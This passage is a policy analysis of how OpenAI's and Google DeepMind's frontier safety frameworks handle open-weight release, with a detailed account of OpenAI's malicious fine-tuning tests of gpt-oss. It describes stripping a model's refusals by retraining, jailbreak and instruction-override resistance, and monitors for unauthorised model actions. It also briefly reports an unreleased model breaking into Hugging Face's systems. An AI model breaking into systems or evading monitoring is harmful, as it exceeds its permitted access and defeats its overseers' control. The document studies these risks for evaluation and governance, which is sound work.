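The scope rule supports the first step of the argument, and OpenAI does lose control of a model once people download its weights. It is harder to establish what the security controls and misuse safeguards are supposed to achieve.

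The security controls in OpenAI's appendix probably don't ban open-weight release, even though a company cannot guard a file and give it away at the same time. Most are ordinary corporate practices, such as layered defences, multi-factor authentication, outside audits and staff who watch for intrusions around the clock. The closest thing to a ban is a line that access "must be strictly limited", which is more likely to be about employees and company systems. It applies to "all models, especially those presenting High capabilities", so if it ruled out publication, it would arguably do so for harmless models too. OpenAI clearly did not intend this, because it explains elsewhere how to test a model before releasing the weights.

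It is also unclear whether the security requirement continues after release. In one passage, OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model and safeguards before it deploys one. Read literally, this would let a company protect the weights only until it published them. Elsewhere, OpenAI calls security essential to reducing the risks of deployment, which suggests that the duty continues. The best argument for reading the security requirement as a ban on open release is that there is little point in spending heavily to stop a weapon-maker from stealing a model they could soon download.

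Under its requirement for misuse safeguards, OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, which OpenAI calls robustness; monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage; or the people with access are trustworthy. For an open-weight model, only robustness is available, because OpenAI can't monitor a model running on other people's computers and nobody can vouch for everyone who might download it.

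For a downloadable model, OpenAI's test largely rules this claim out. The company fine-tunes the model to see what an attacker with the weights could extract. If the fine-tuned version reaches High, OpenAI has shown that someone can extract the dangerous help. If it stays below High, OpenAI doesn't need the safeguards. The same applies to removing hazardous material from the training data, because successful removal should lower the rating itself.

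A small gap remains between what OpenAI tests and what outsiders could do with the published weights. OpenAI may test a separate variant that never learned to refuse, while outsiders would have to start from the published version and undo its safety training. If that training were extremely hard to undo, the variant could reach High even though attackers could not bring the published model to that level. OpenAI could then claim robustness and publish the model. This exception is sensible, but it would be very hard to meet with present methods.

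The framework is vaguer about how good the safeguards have to be. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk but puts no number on it, and it describes the safeguards in the appendix as illustrations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, objects that OpenAI generally does not say how confident it has to be in its safeguards, and that the policy therefore "isn't much of a commitment". For a High model in biology or cybersecurity, this probably matters less for open release than for hosting, because it is much harder to argue that having no filter is sufficient than to argue that a filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks is.

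### The exception for self-improvement

The argument for a ban is much weaker for a model that is High in self-improvement but stays below High in biology and cybersecurity even after fine-tuning. OpenAI lists only security controls as a requirement for such a model, so the strongest argument for a ban, which depends on requiring safeguards against misuse before external deployment, does not apply.

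The argument from purpose is also weaker for self-improvement than for biology. In biology, security keeps a dangerous tool from people who might use it to kill. In self-improvement, OpenAI presents High as a milestone on the way to Critical. By the time it reaches High, the company should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need later. This is a reason to build good security early, but it does not show that an outsider with a High model could cause severe harm.

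However, OpenAI also makes a general promise, with no exception for self-improvement, that every model at High will have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before deployment. A member of the Safety Advisory Group could argue that keeping the model hosted is such a safeguard, because publishing it would give every other AI developer, including those with poor safety practices, a large supply of capable research assistants and so bring fully automated AI research closer. A colleague could answer that OpenAI wrote specific requirements for this category and left out misuse safeguards. Version 2 does not settle the disagreement, so the chief executive has to decide.

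This combination may be rare. A model that works as well as a good research engineer is likely to be good at finding software flaws too, and a High rating in cybersecurity would bring back the misuse safeguards. But the gap still exists, because a developer could train a narrower model for machine-learning research and try to limit its hacking ability.

### The 2023 version was stricter

The first version did not have this gap. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which covers published weights. A model could be deployed only if it was rated medium or lower after safeguards in all four categories the framework then used: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy.

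OpenAI's 2023 framework included self-improvement under model autonomy. A model was high in this category if it could carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks that would be a significant step towards improving itself. OpenAI could not deploy such a model until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium. Those safeguards could include restricting a hosted model to trusted customers, but a downloadable model would have needed safeguards that the people downloading it could not remove. The 2025 framework defines high differently, so some models might have qualified under one definition and not the other. Even so, in 2025 OpenAI replaced the limit on deployment with a requirement for security alone.

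The first version also gave a clearer reason for protecting the weights, which was to prevent thieves from getting round OpenAI's safeguards by copying the model. The same reasoning applies to publication, because a person who downloads a model also gets round the safeguards. One option OpenAI listed for high-risk models was to make them available only for use in restricted environments with strong technical controls. Version 2 has no equivalent phrase.

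In 2023, OpenAI planned to test models by fine-tuning them for misuse, whether or not it intended to publish the model's weights. Version 2 makes this kind of testing depend on the access attackers will have. This is cheaper and arguably more accurate for a hosted model that customers cannot retrain, but OpenAI would need to run new tests if it later decided to publish the weights.

OpenAI also stopped repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, calling that method a "flawed approach". The change makes sense for hosted models, because an account ban doesn't alter a model's score and a model that refuses every test question may still be jailbroken. But the old method suited downloadable models fairly well. They have few safeguards outside the weights, so a test that fine-tuned the protected model would have measured most of their protection. If fine-tuning had returned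 the score to high, the 2023 rule would have fairly clearly ruled out publication.

### Is an unwritten rule good enough?

OpenAI and Meta each apply one set of thresholds to both channels, mainly because the harm does not depend on how the attacker got the model. OpenAI's approach has the further advantage that its Safety Advisory Group assesses each deployment individually. Fine-tuning through an API, a copy for a security firm and a public download can therefore get different answers without separate thresholds. A flat ban on releasing the weights of models that reach the High threshold might stop OpenAI from giving a copy to a well-guarded laboratory that needs one for vaccine research. If researchers invent safeguards that survive retraining, OpenAI can also count them in its assessments without rewriting the policy.

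However, OpenAI could easily abandon a rule that readers have to assemble from the scope section, the table of thresholds and two appendices. It could dispute one step in that reasoning, publish a High model's weights and maintain that it had followed the framework. If the rule were explicit, OpenAI would first have to change the text, and people would notice. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, summarises the thresholds and the new reports but does not mention published weights, so a reader who relied on it would not learn that the rules affect open-weight release.

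Having only one threshold also means that a model just below High needs no High-standard safeguards, however OpenAI deploys it. Version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical role. OpenAI accepts that any single round of tests gives a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use it. If a model turns out to be High six months after launch, OpenAI can add filters if it hosts the model, but can do little if it has published the weights. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but a lower threshold for open release would provide a definite margin.

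The case for leaving the rule unwritten is reasonably good in biology and cybersecurity, where the inference is strong and an open release at High would be very hard to defend, but it is poor in self-improvement. OpenAI could fix that by adding a sentence that requires a High model in any category to stay under its control unless the safeguards hold up against retraining. This would still allow copies for vetted partners if OpenAI kept control of them through contracts and inspections.

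### A Critical model and a promised rewrite

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. But on 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including encryption and stronger protection for the weights, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

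OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) eleven days later. It had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, but some work on Astra continued under the new controls. The post was also a response to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and promised to develop the framework accordingly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress.

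OpenAI released Astra without waiting for the new text. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The document's link to the framework still led to the April 2025 version. Two days later, OpenAI launched the model as a hosted product, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model depend heavily on hosting. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve, and OpenAI relies on classifiers, account-level restrictions and later investigation to catch such cases. It also limited the most advanced hacking features, at first to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety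 overview* (2026), another system monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever a customer lets it use tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI estimated that similar monitoring inside the company uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored model. Someone running a downloaded copy would have little reason to use that much computing power on monitoring, and an attacker would have no reason to.

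If OpenAI published Astra's weights, the model's refusals would be the only safeguard to go with them, and users could try to train those away. The hosted release is therefore consistent with an implied ban on open release. It also shows how freely OpenAI can interpret its own rules. Version 2 required the company to halt development at Critical until it had specified suitable standards. OpenAI paused parts of the work, described its safeguards for Astra in a series of posts, and went ahead without first publishing a general Critical standard in the framework. It would presumably have at least as much freedom to interpret an unwritten rule about weights.

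The first version of the framework made OpenAI's preparedness team responsible for running the evaluations and keeping the ratings up to date. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

By early December 2026 OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. When it issued a separate document on legal requirements in May, it called the framework the foundation of its approach. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers safeguards during research, internal use and external deployment, but it describes the company's practices and is not a new edition of the framework. The August announcement of the rewrite does not mention open-weight release. The changes it describes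 concern monitoring, alignment and security on systems OpenAI runs itself, so the new version could easily leave the treatment of published weights as it was in 2025.

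## The gpt-oss release: testing a maliciously fine-tuned model

On 5 August 2025, less than four months after writing version 2 of its framework, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. Before the release, it applied the framework by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then checking whether it had reached High. OpenAI concluded that it had not. The evidence for that conclusion is much stronger in hacking than in biology.

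### Two delays before the release

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced plans for a new open-weight model (heise online, *OpenAI publishes new open models*). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said the company was planning it because start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (Willison, 2025).

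OpenAI first aimed to release gpt-oss in June. Altman postponed the launch because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025), so the first delay had no obvious connection with safety. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he announced a second delay, writing that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. Gizmodo (2025) also quotes him explaining that he was cautious because weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

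OpenAI published the models 25 days later. Altman called them the result of "billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025). The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one has 21 billion and needs as little as 16 gigabytes, which many ordinary computers have.

### The two questions

OpenAI began by testing gpt-oss-120b in the form it meant to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts this default version below High in all three of the framework's categories. For a hosted model that customers can't retrain, the capability assessment might have ended there. But OpenAI had argued in an earlier comment to a US government agency that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it. It therefore investigated two further questions:

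- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would releasing the model significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

The question about High follows from OpenAI's framework, which requires tests to match the access attackers will have. OpenAI added the question about other open models, which the framework doesn't require because it rates biology against the tools of 2021 and not against rival models. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain the addition in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They write that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm a model adds to existing technology, because OpenAI can do so little after publishing an open model. The extra question made the assessment stricter, since a model could stay below High and still be a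 large step beyond anything people could already download. OpenAI did not specify in the model card what it would have done in that case.

OpenAI did not include self-improvement in the malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was not close to High in this category and that a little more training was unlikely to change that, because the model had already practised many software and research tasks. OpenAI did test the default model and a version without refusals. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software projects, gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4 per cent of tasks and OpenAI's hosted model o3 solved 69.1 per cent. Even o3 was below High for self-improvement. Omitting this fine-tuning was reasonable for this model, although the decision rested on a prediction about further training rather than an experiment.

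OpenAI also warns in the model card that developers may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. These developers rely partly on the model to follow their instructions when a user tries to override them. In a test of this, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78 per cent of attempts, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of roughly similar ability.

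### A well-equipped attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain it extensively. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of that amount. For the test, OpenAI also used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, a system outsiders do not have. The assumption is generous for a criminal or terrorist group, though a government could spend more.

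OpenAI first used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward as a model attempts tasks, to remove refusals. The published model gives a safe response to about 98 per cent of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, but the retrained version refused almost no unsafe requests. It kept its performance on a general science test.

OpenAI then tried to raise the model's ability in each field. In biology, it trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material in biology and chemistry. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI added practice at that. In cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the same kind of hacking puzzle that Meta uses. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, and OpenAI blocked sites that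 contained the solutions.

OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b and did not release the retrained versions. The smaller model scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 80.1 per cent for the larger one, so it was unlikely to be the more dangerous in biology. The experiments used a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, so the scores in the paper differ slightly from those in the model card.

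The most important comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. If the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it should be below High too. In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model. OpenAI did not use its newer ChatGPT agent as the upper limit because it had been treating that product as High in biology since July. The open comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all Chinese.

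### Biology: good answers, weak troubleshooting

OpenAI compared the models with human experts on five main biology tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Human baseline | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answer open questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Solve problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
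| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that normally require hands-on experience | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Work out what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for procedures that are not online | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The retrained model had a lot of biology knowledge but was worse than the experts at diagnosing failed experiments. It scored below o3 on every test except possibly the one for tacit knowledge. On that test, Wallace and colleagues report it one point ahead of o3, a difference that hardly matters in itself, while the model card reports o3 ahead.

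The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High. The comparison with o3 supports this only if o3 was safely below the threshold, and METR describes o3 as close to it. o3 beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI had used before, falling short only on ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting. The case for rating either model below High therefore depends largely on its weakness at troubleshooting.

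TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this assessment, gives that case some independent support. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used in their own laboratories, and OpenAI compared the models with 12 experts on one question about each. None of the models, including o3, reached the threshold of 36.4 per cent. But 52 questions is a small sample. For a model that would answer 30 per cent of such questions correctly in the long run, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about

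1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points in either direction. A model that scored just below the threshold could easily be as good as the experts who set it.

The tests also measured the model's answers rather than what a novice could do in a laboratory with its help. Most questions were harmless substitutes for the steps that OpenAI considers bottlenecks. A model might do badly on them and still help a patient beginner who can ask many follow-up questions, or do well and be of little use to someone who has never handled a pipette. gpt-oss could not process images, which would limit its use in a real laboratory.

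SecureBio helped OpenAI run four further tests. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand, and it found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. This outside evidence supports OpenAI's ranking of the models but does not establish how far gpt-oss or o3 was from High.

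One safeguard, filtering the training data, had little measurable effect. OpenAI had removed hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of some biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. The researchers suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by restoring the missing data. They did not test this, and they list it as one way they may have underestimated the worst case.

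### Hacking: far from High

In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. On the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI had kept out of the training set, the retrained model's improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3.

Wallace and colleagues looked into why. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped either, because the model did not try it in 74 per cent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and letting the model choose between several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

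An attacker could also simply try again many times. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for a model's tendency to fail repeatedly for the same reason. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would help only as much as about 19 independent ones. Using values fitted to their data, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. Meta's 2026 framework provisionally rates a model as high if it solves 75 per cent within ten attempts, although Meta uses different challenges.

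Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer can feasibly make several hundred attempts, but that many attempts would be much riskier for someone breaking into a live network, where each failure may alert the defenders.

OpenAI's harder test used five simulated networks, in which the model had to chain several steps to reach a goal. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that the models had some successes when given a rough plan, but the model card reports none.

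These results support the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion better than the biology scores do, because a model that can't finish a simplified exercise without help is far from able to automate large attacks. The main reservation is that the training challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffolding was fairly basic. Better scaffolding might have raised the scores, but probably not enough to close a gap this wide.

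### Did the release advance open models?

OpenAI first compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available at the time, and found gpt-oss somewhat better. While OpenAI was still testing, other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. After adding these two to the comparison, OpenAI found that at least one existing open model came near the retrained gpt-oss on most tests, and that no open model was consistently best. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models.

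On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the original and the retrained gpt-oss beat rival open models by a statistically significant margin. This is awkward because weakness in troubleshooting was what kept the models below High. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

The comparison was also uneven, mostly in a way that strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI retrained its own model for biology and gave it a browser, but it did not retrain the rival models, which had no browser on most tests. With the same treatment, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added less. Refusals could have distorted the results on the long-form questions, so OpenAI used jailbreak prompts on the three Chinese models there, according to a later web version of the model card.

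However, test scores don't capture everything that makes a model useful to an attacker. The researchers say they did not account for how easy a model is to fine-tune or run. A model that fits on one chip may be usable by people who could not run a larger model with the same score, and gpt-oss was small for its ability. The researchers also warn that a series of slightly better releases could bring open models to High without any single large step. OpenAI therefore had good reason to ask separately whether the model reached High.

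### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage comparing the published paper's treatment of thresholds with an earlier draft's.

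The reviewers saw that draft, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. These came from a trial run in which OpenAI had maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the feedback, so METR mainly advised on a plan and later read the published results. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, either for drawing out dangerous abilities or for additional tests.

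METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Three of the urgent ones led to clear changes in the experiments or the way OpenAI reported them:

- An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again.
- OpenAI added training material that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, using laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors.
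- OpenAI reported results for a version that had only lost its refusals, which helps readers separate unwillingness from inability.

OpenAI also described the attacker's assumed resources more clearly and showed how performance changed with more attempts. It did not fully adopt the reviewers' recommendation to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests, replying that it had tried this in some and expected little benefit from it in the others. METR counts eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented and says OpenAI claimed nine.

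The remaining urgent recommendation was for clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

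The lack of published thresholds is the most serious weakness in the public case for the release. The retrained model beat the human baseline on some biology tests and fell short of it on others. Without the thresholds, a reader cannot tell whether the model missed High by a wide margin or by one test. An outsider with only the framework and the scores could not have confidently predicted the Safety Advisory Group's decision.

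METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether the thresholds were right, or to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result. A criminal could download that version and benefit from the start-up's money and expertise. The review is good evidence that OpenAI seriously tried to find the worst case, but METR did not endorse the release.

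METR has since gained closer access to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists METR as one of four organisations now working on site to assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring.

### Open models since gpt-oss

OpenAI's later open-weight models have been specialised tools. In October 2025 the company released two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which label content according to a policy the user supplies. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI made them by training the gpt-oss models further. The report includes tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions. In April 2026 OpenAI published Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text.

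It is unclear whether OpenAI repeated the malicious fine-tuning for either release. There was little reason to do so for gpt-oss-safeguard, because an attacker could already start from gpt-oss. A small model for masking names and addresses is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. The main models that OpenAI announced between July and early November 2026, including GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 family, were hosted products.

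The gpt-oss scores look low compared with those of newer models. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simplified network exercise without help. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Open models such as Meta's Muse Spark Open have also advanced. Someone looking for the most dangerous model to download would no longer choose gpt-oss, so the risk it adds has probably fallen since its release.

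A new open model near the frontier would be a much harder case for OpenAI. If open models still trail by the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for hacking, somebody could publish a model with Astra's abilities between January and April 2027. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require "new approaches", such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks. They did not suggest that OpenAI could publish a High model with its existing safeguards, which fits the implied ban in OpenAI's framework.

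## Google DeepMind: release allowed if its benefits are judged to outweigh the risks

Google offers its strongest models, the Gemini family, as hosted services. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. Google's framework addresses whether it could publish a dangerous model, which OpenAI leaves readers to infer. Google may omit the usual protection for the weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", but it does not explain how to make that judgement. This exception covers only the protection of the weights. A dangerous model must also meet a condition on deployment safeguards, which Google has not waived for open releases.

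### Critical levels, tracked levels and alerts

The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities with which a model could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. Google does not quantify either term.

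| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | None given |
| The same weapons, critical | Helps such people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Hacking, critical | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
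| Manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | None given |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
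| AI research automation, critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google added level 2+ to cover disloyal employees and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. For misuse, Google compares the help a model gives with what people could do without any generative AI, so the existence of a rival's model does not lower the rating.

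Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so an alert leads to a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. This margin works well for a model that Google continues to develop and test, but it offers less protection for a downloadable model because other people can keep improving their copies between Google's tests.

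Under the framework, a model that has reached none of these levels poses an acceptable risk, so Google may deploy it in any form, including as a download, without weighing the benefits.

### Two conditions and one exception

If a model has reached a level for misuse, Google sets two conditions for releasing it outside the company:

- **Deployment safeguards.** They must bring the residual risk down to an acceptable level. Google considers how well they work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have misused such models, and whether similarly capable models are already public. At a critical level it also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
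- **Weight security.** Google can meet this condition in any of three ways. It can reach the recommended security level, it can judge that its existing security is adequate for some other reason, or it can judge that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

Without the exception for open release, the security condition would forbid openly releasing any model at a critical level, even if researchers had invented safeguards that nobody could remove.

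Google's exception for releases whose benefits are judged to outweigh the risks applies however capable the model is. The same wording covers a model that could replace Google's own AI researchers. Google recommends "exceptional security" for such a model and warns that unrestricted access to it could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence.

### Does the condition on safeguards still apply?

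Google's framework strongly suggests that its rule for external deployment also applies to open-weight release. Under that rule, Google promises to deploy a model at one of these capability levels externally only after an internal body has found the residual risk acceptable. Google defines external deployment as releasing a model to anyone outside the company, including general releases to the public, which clearly covers published weights. The exception for releases whose benefits are judged to outweigh the risks appears only in the separate passage on weight security.

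Google would have few ways to meet this condition if it published the weights. Its examples of safeguards against misuse are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detecting and patching jailbreaks, verifying users, and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Only the safety training would stay with a downloaded model, and outsiders could try to remove it. A bounty could still reveal flaws before release, and Google could verify people who download the model from its own site, but not those who get a copy elsewhere.

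Several of the factors in Google's risk assessment also count against open release. Google considers whether people could circumvent or deactivate the safeguards, and whether the model might become more capable after the assessment. It also notes that public deployments may be riskier than small private ones. It justifies weight security by pointing out that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove any safeguard.

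On a strict reading, Google could therefore almost never publish a model that had reached a level for misuse. In the hypothetical example of the 200 would-be attackers, where publication led to 16 successful attacks and the limit was two, Google would have to keep the model hosted however large the benefits of publishing it. Weighing the benefits would be an extra test for models whose residual risk was already acceptable.

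A strict reading of the safeguards condition fits the text better than a loose one, because every factor Google lists under it concerns the likelihood or severity of harm. But a looser reading is possible, because Google decides what "acceptable" means and presents these factors as examples, so a committee could add benefits to them. Google also writes that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". On this reading, a committee could use the benefits once to waive weight security and again to call 16 attacks acceptable.

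The safeguards condition also covers models that reach a critical level for AI research, so Google avoids the gap in OpenAI's rules on self-improvement.

One weakness of the framework is that, at the tracked level for stealth, Google can accept a model because it is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but an outsider with the weights could train those tendencies into it.

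The other weakness arises when Google hosts a model first and publishes its weights later. Google requires a new capability assessment when a later version of a model has gained important abilities. This rule would not apply if Google hosted a model for a year and then published it unchanged, even though outsiders could then retrain it. OpenAI, by contrast, lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment. Google would still have to review the residual risk of a model already at a tracked or critical level, but it could publish a model that had been just below every level without a new assessment or a risk review.

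### Who weighs the benefits, and how?

Google writes that "we assess" whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but does not say who "we" refers to. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether residual risk is acceptable, but Google does not name it either. The governance section is one short paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews. In the earlier version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could approve the response to an alert.

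The framework gives no method for weighing benefits against risks. Google does not specify which benefits count, who has to receive them, or what happens if the evidence is unclear. It only acknowledges that its risk assessments will often be partly subjective.

This matters because the answer can depend on a number nobody knows. Suppose that publishing a model would save 50 lives a year through better medical research, but would also make an attack that kills 100,000 people slightly more likely. If the yearly probability rises by 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss is

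100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 lives

and the benefits are larger. If it rises by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is 100 lives, and they are smaller. No test can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities, so two careful committees could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

Google does not commit to publishing its reasoning. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments. An outsider with the test results and the framework could not predict the release decision, and might not be able to reconstruct it afterwards.

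### How the clause developed

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had no exception for open release. Google promised not to deploy a model at a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and warned that releasing weights might let people remove those safeguards. But it had not yet decided how much weight security each critical level needed, so it is unclear how strict the rule would have been.

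Version 1.0 covered fine-tuning better than later versions do. In a footnote, Google included in a model's capabilities those that would result from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning". For an open model, this would clearly include retraining by outsiders. In later versions, Google instead describes testing models with scaffolding and "other augmentations", which could include fine-tuning but need not.

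The clause first appeared in version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), as one reason Google might adjust the recommended security levels. Google presented it as an example of how its "empirical understanding of the risks" might change, which is odd, because learning that a release has large benefits does not change anyone's understanding of its risks. Version 2.0 required a safety case only for "general availability" deployments, meaning public ones intended for production use without significant restrictions. Google could perhaps have avoided the requirement by publishing a model as an experiment or under a restrictive licence.

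In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended the safety case to all external deployments and moved the clause into the criteria for accepting risk. But Google introduced those criteria with the words "if, for example", so neither was strictly necessary.

Version 3.1 drops "for example", which makes the condition on safeguards much firmer and makes the exception for open release an established part of the rules. Google also extended the exception to the new tracked levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that version 3.1 was the only one Google published without a press release.

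### A defensible judgement that binds nobody

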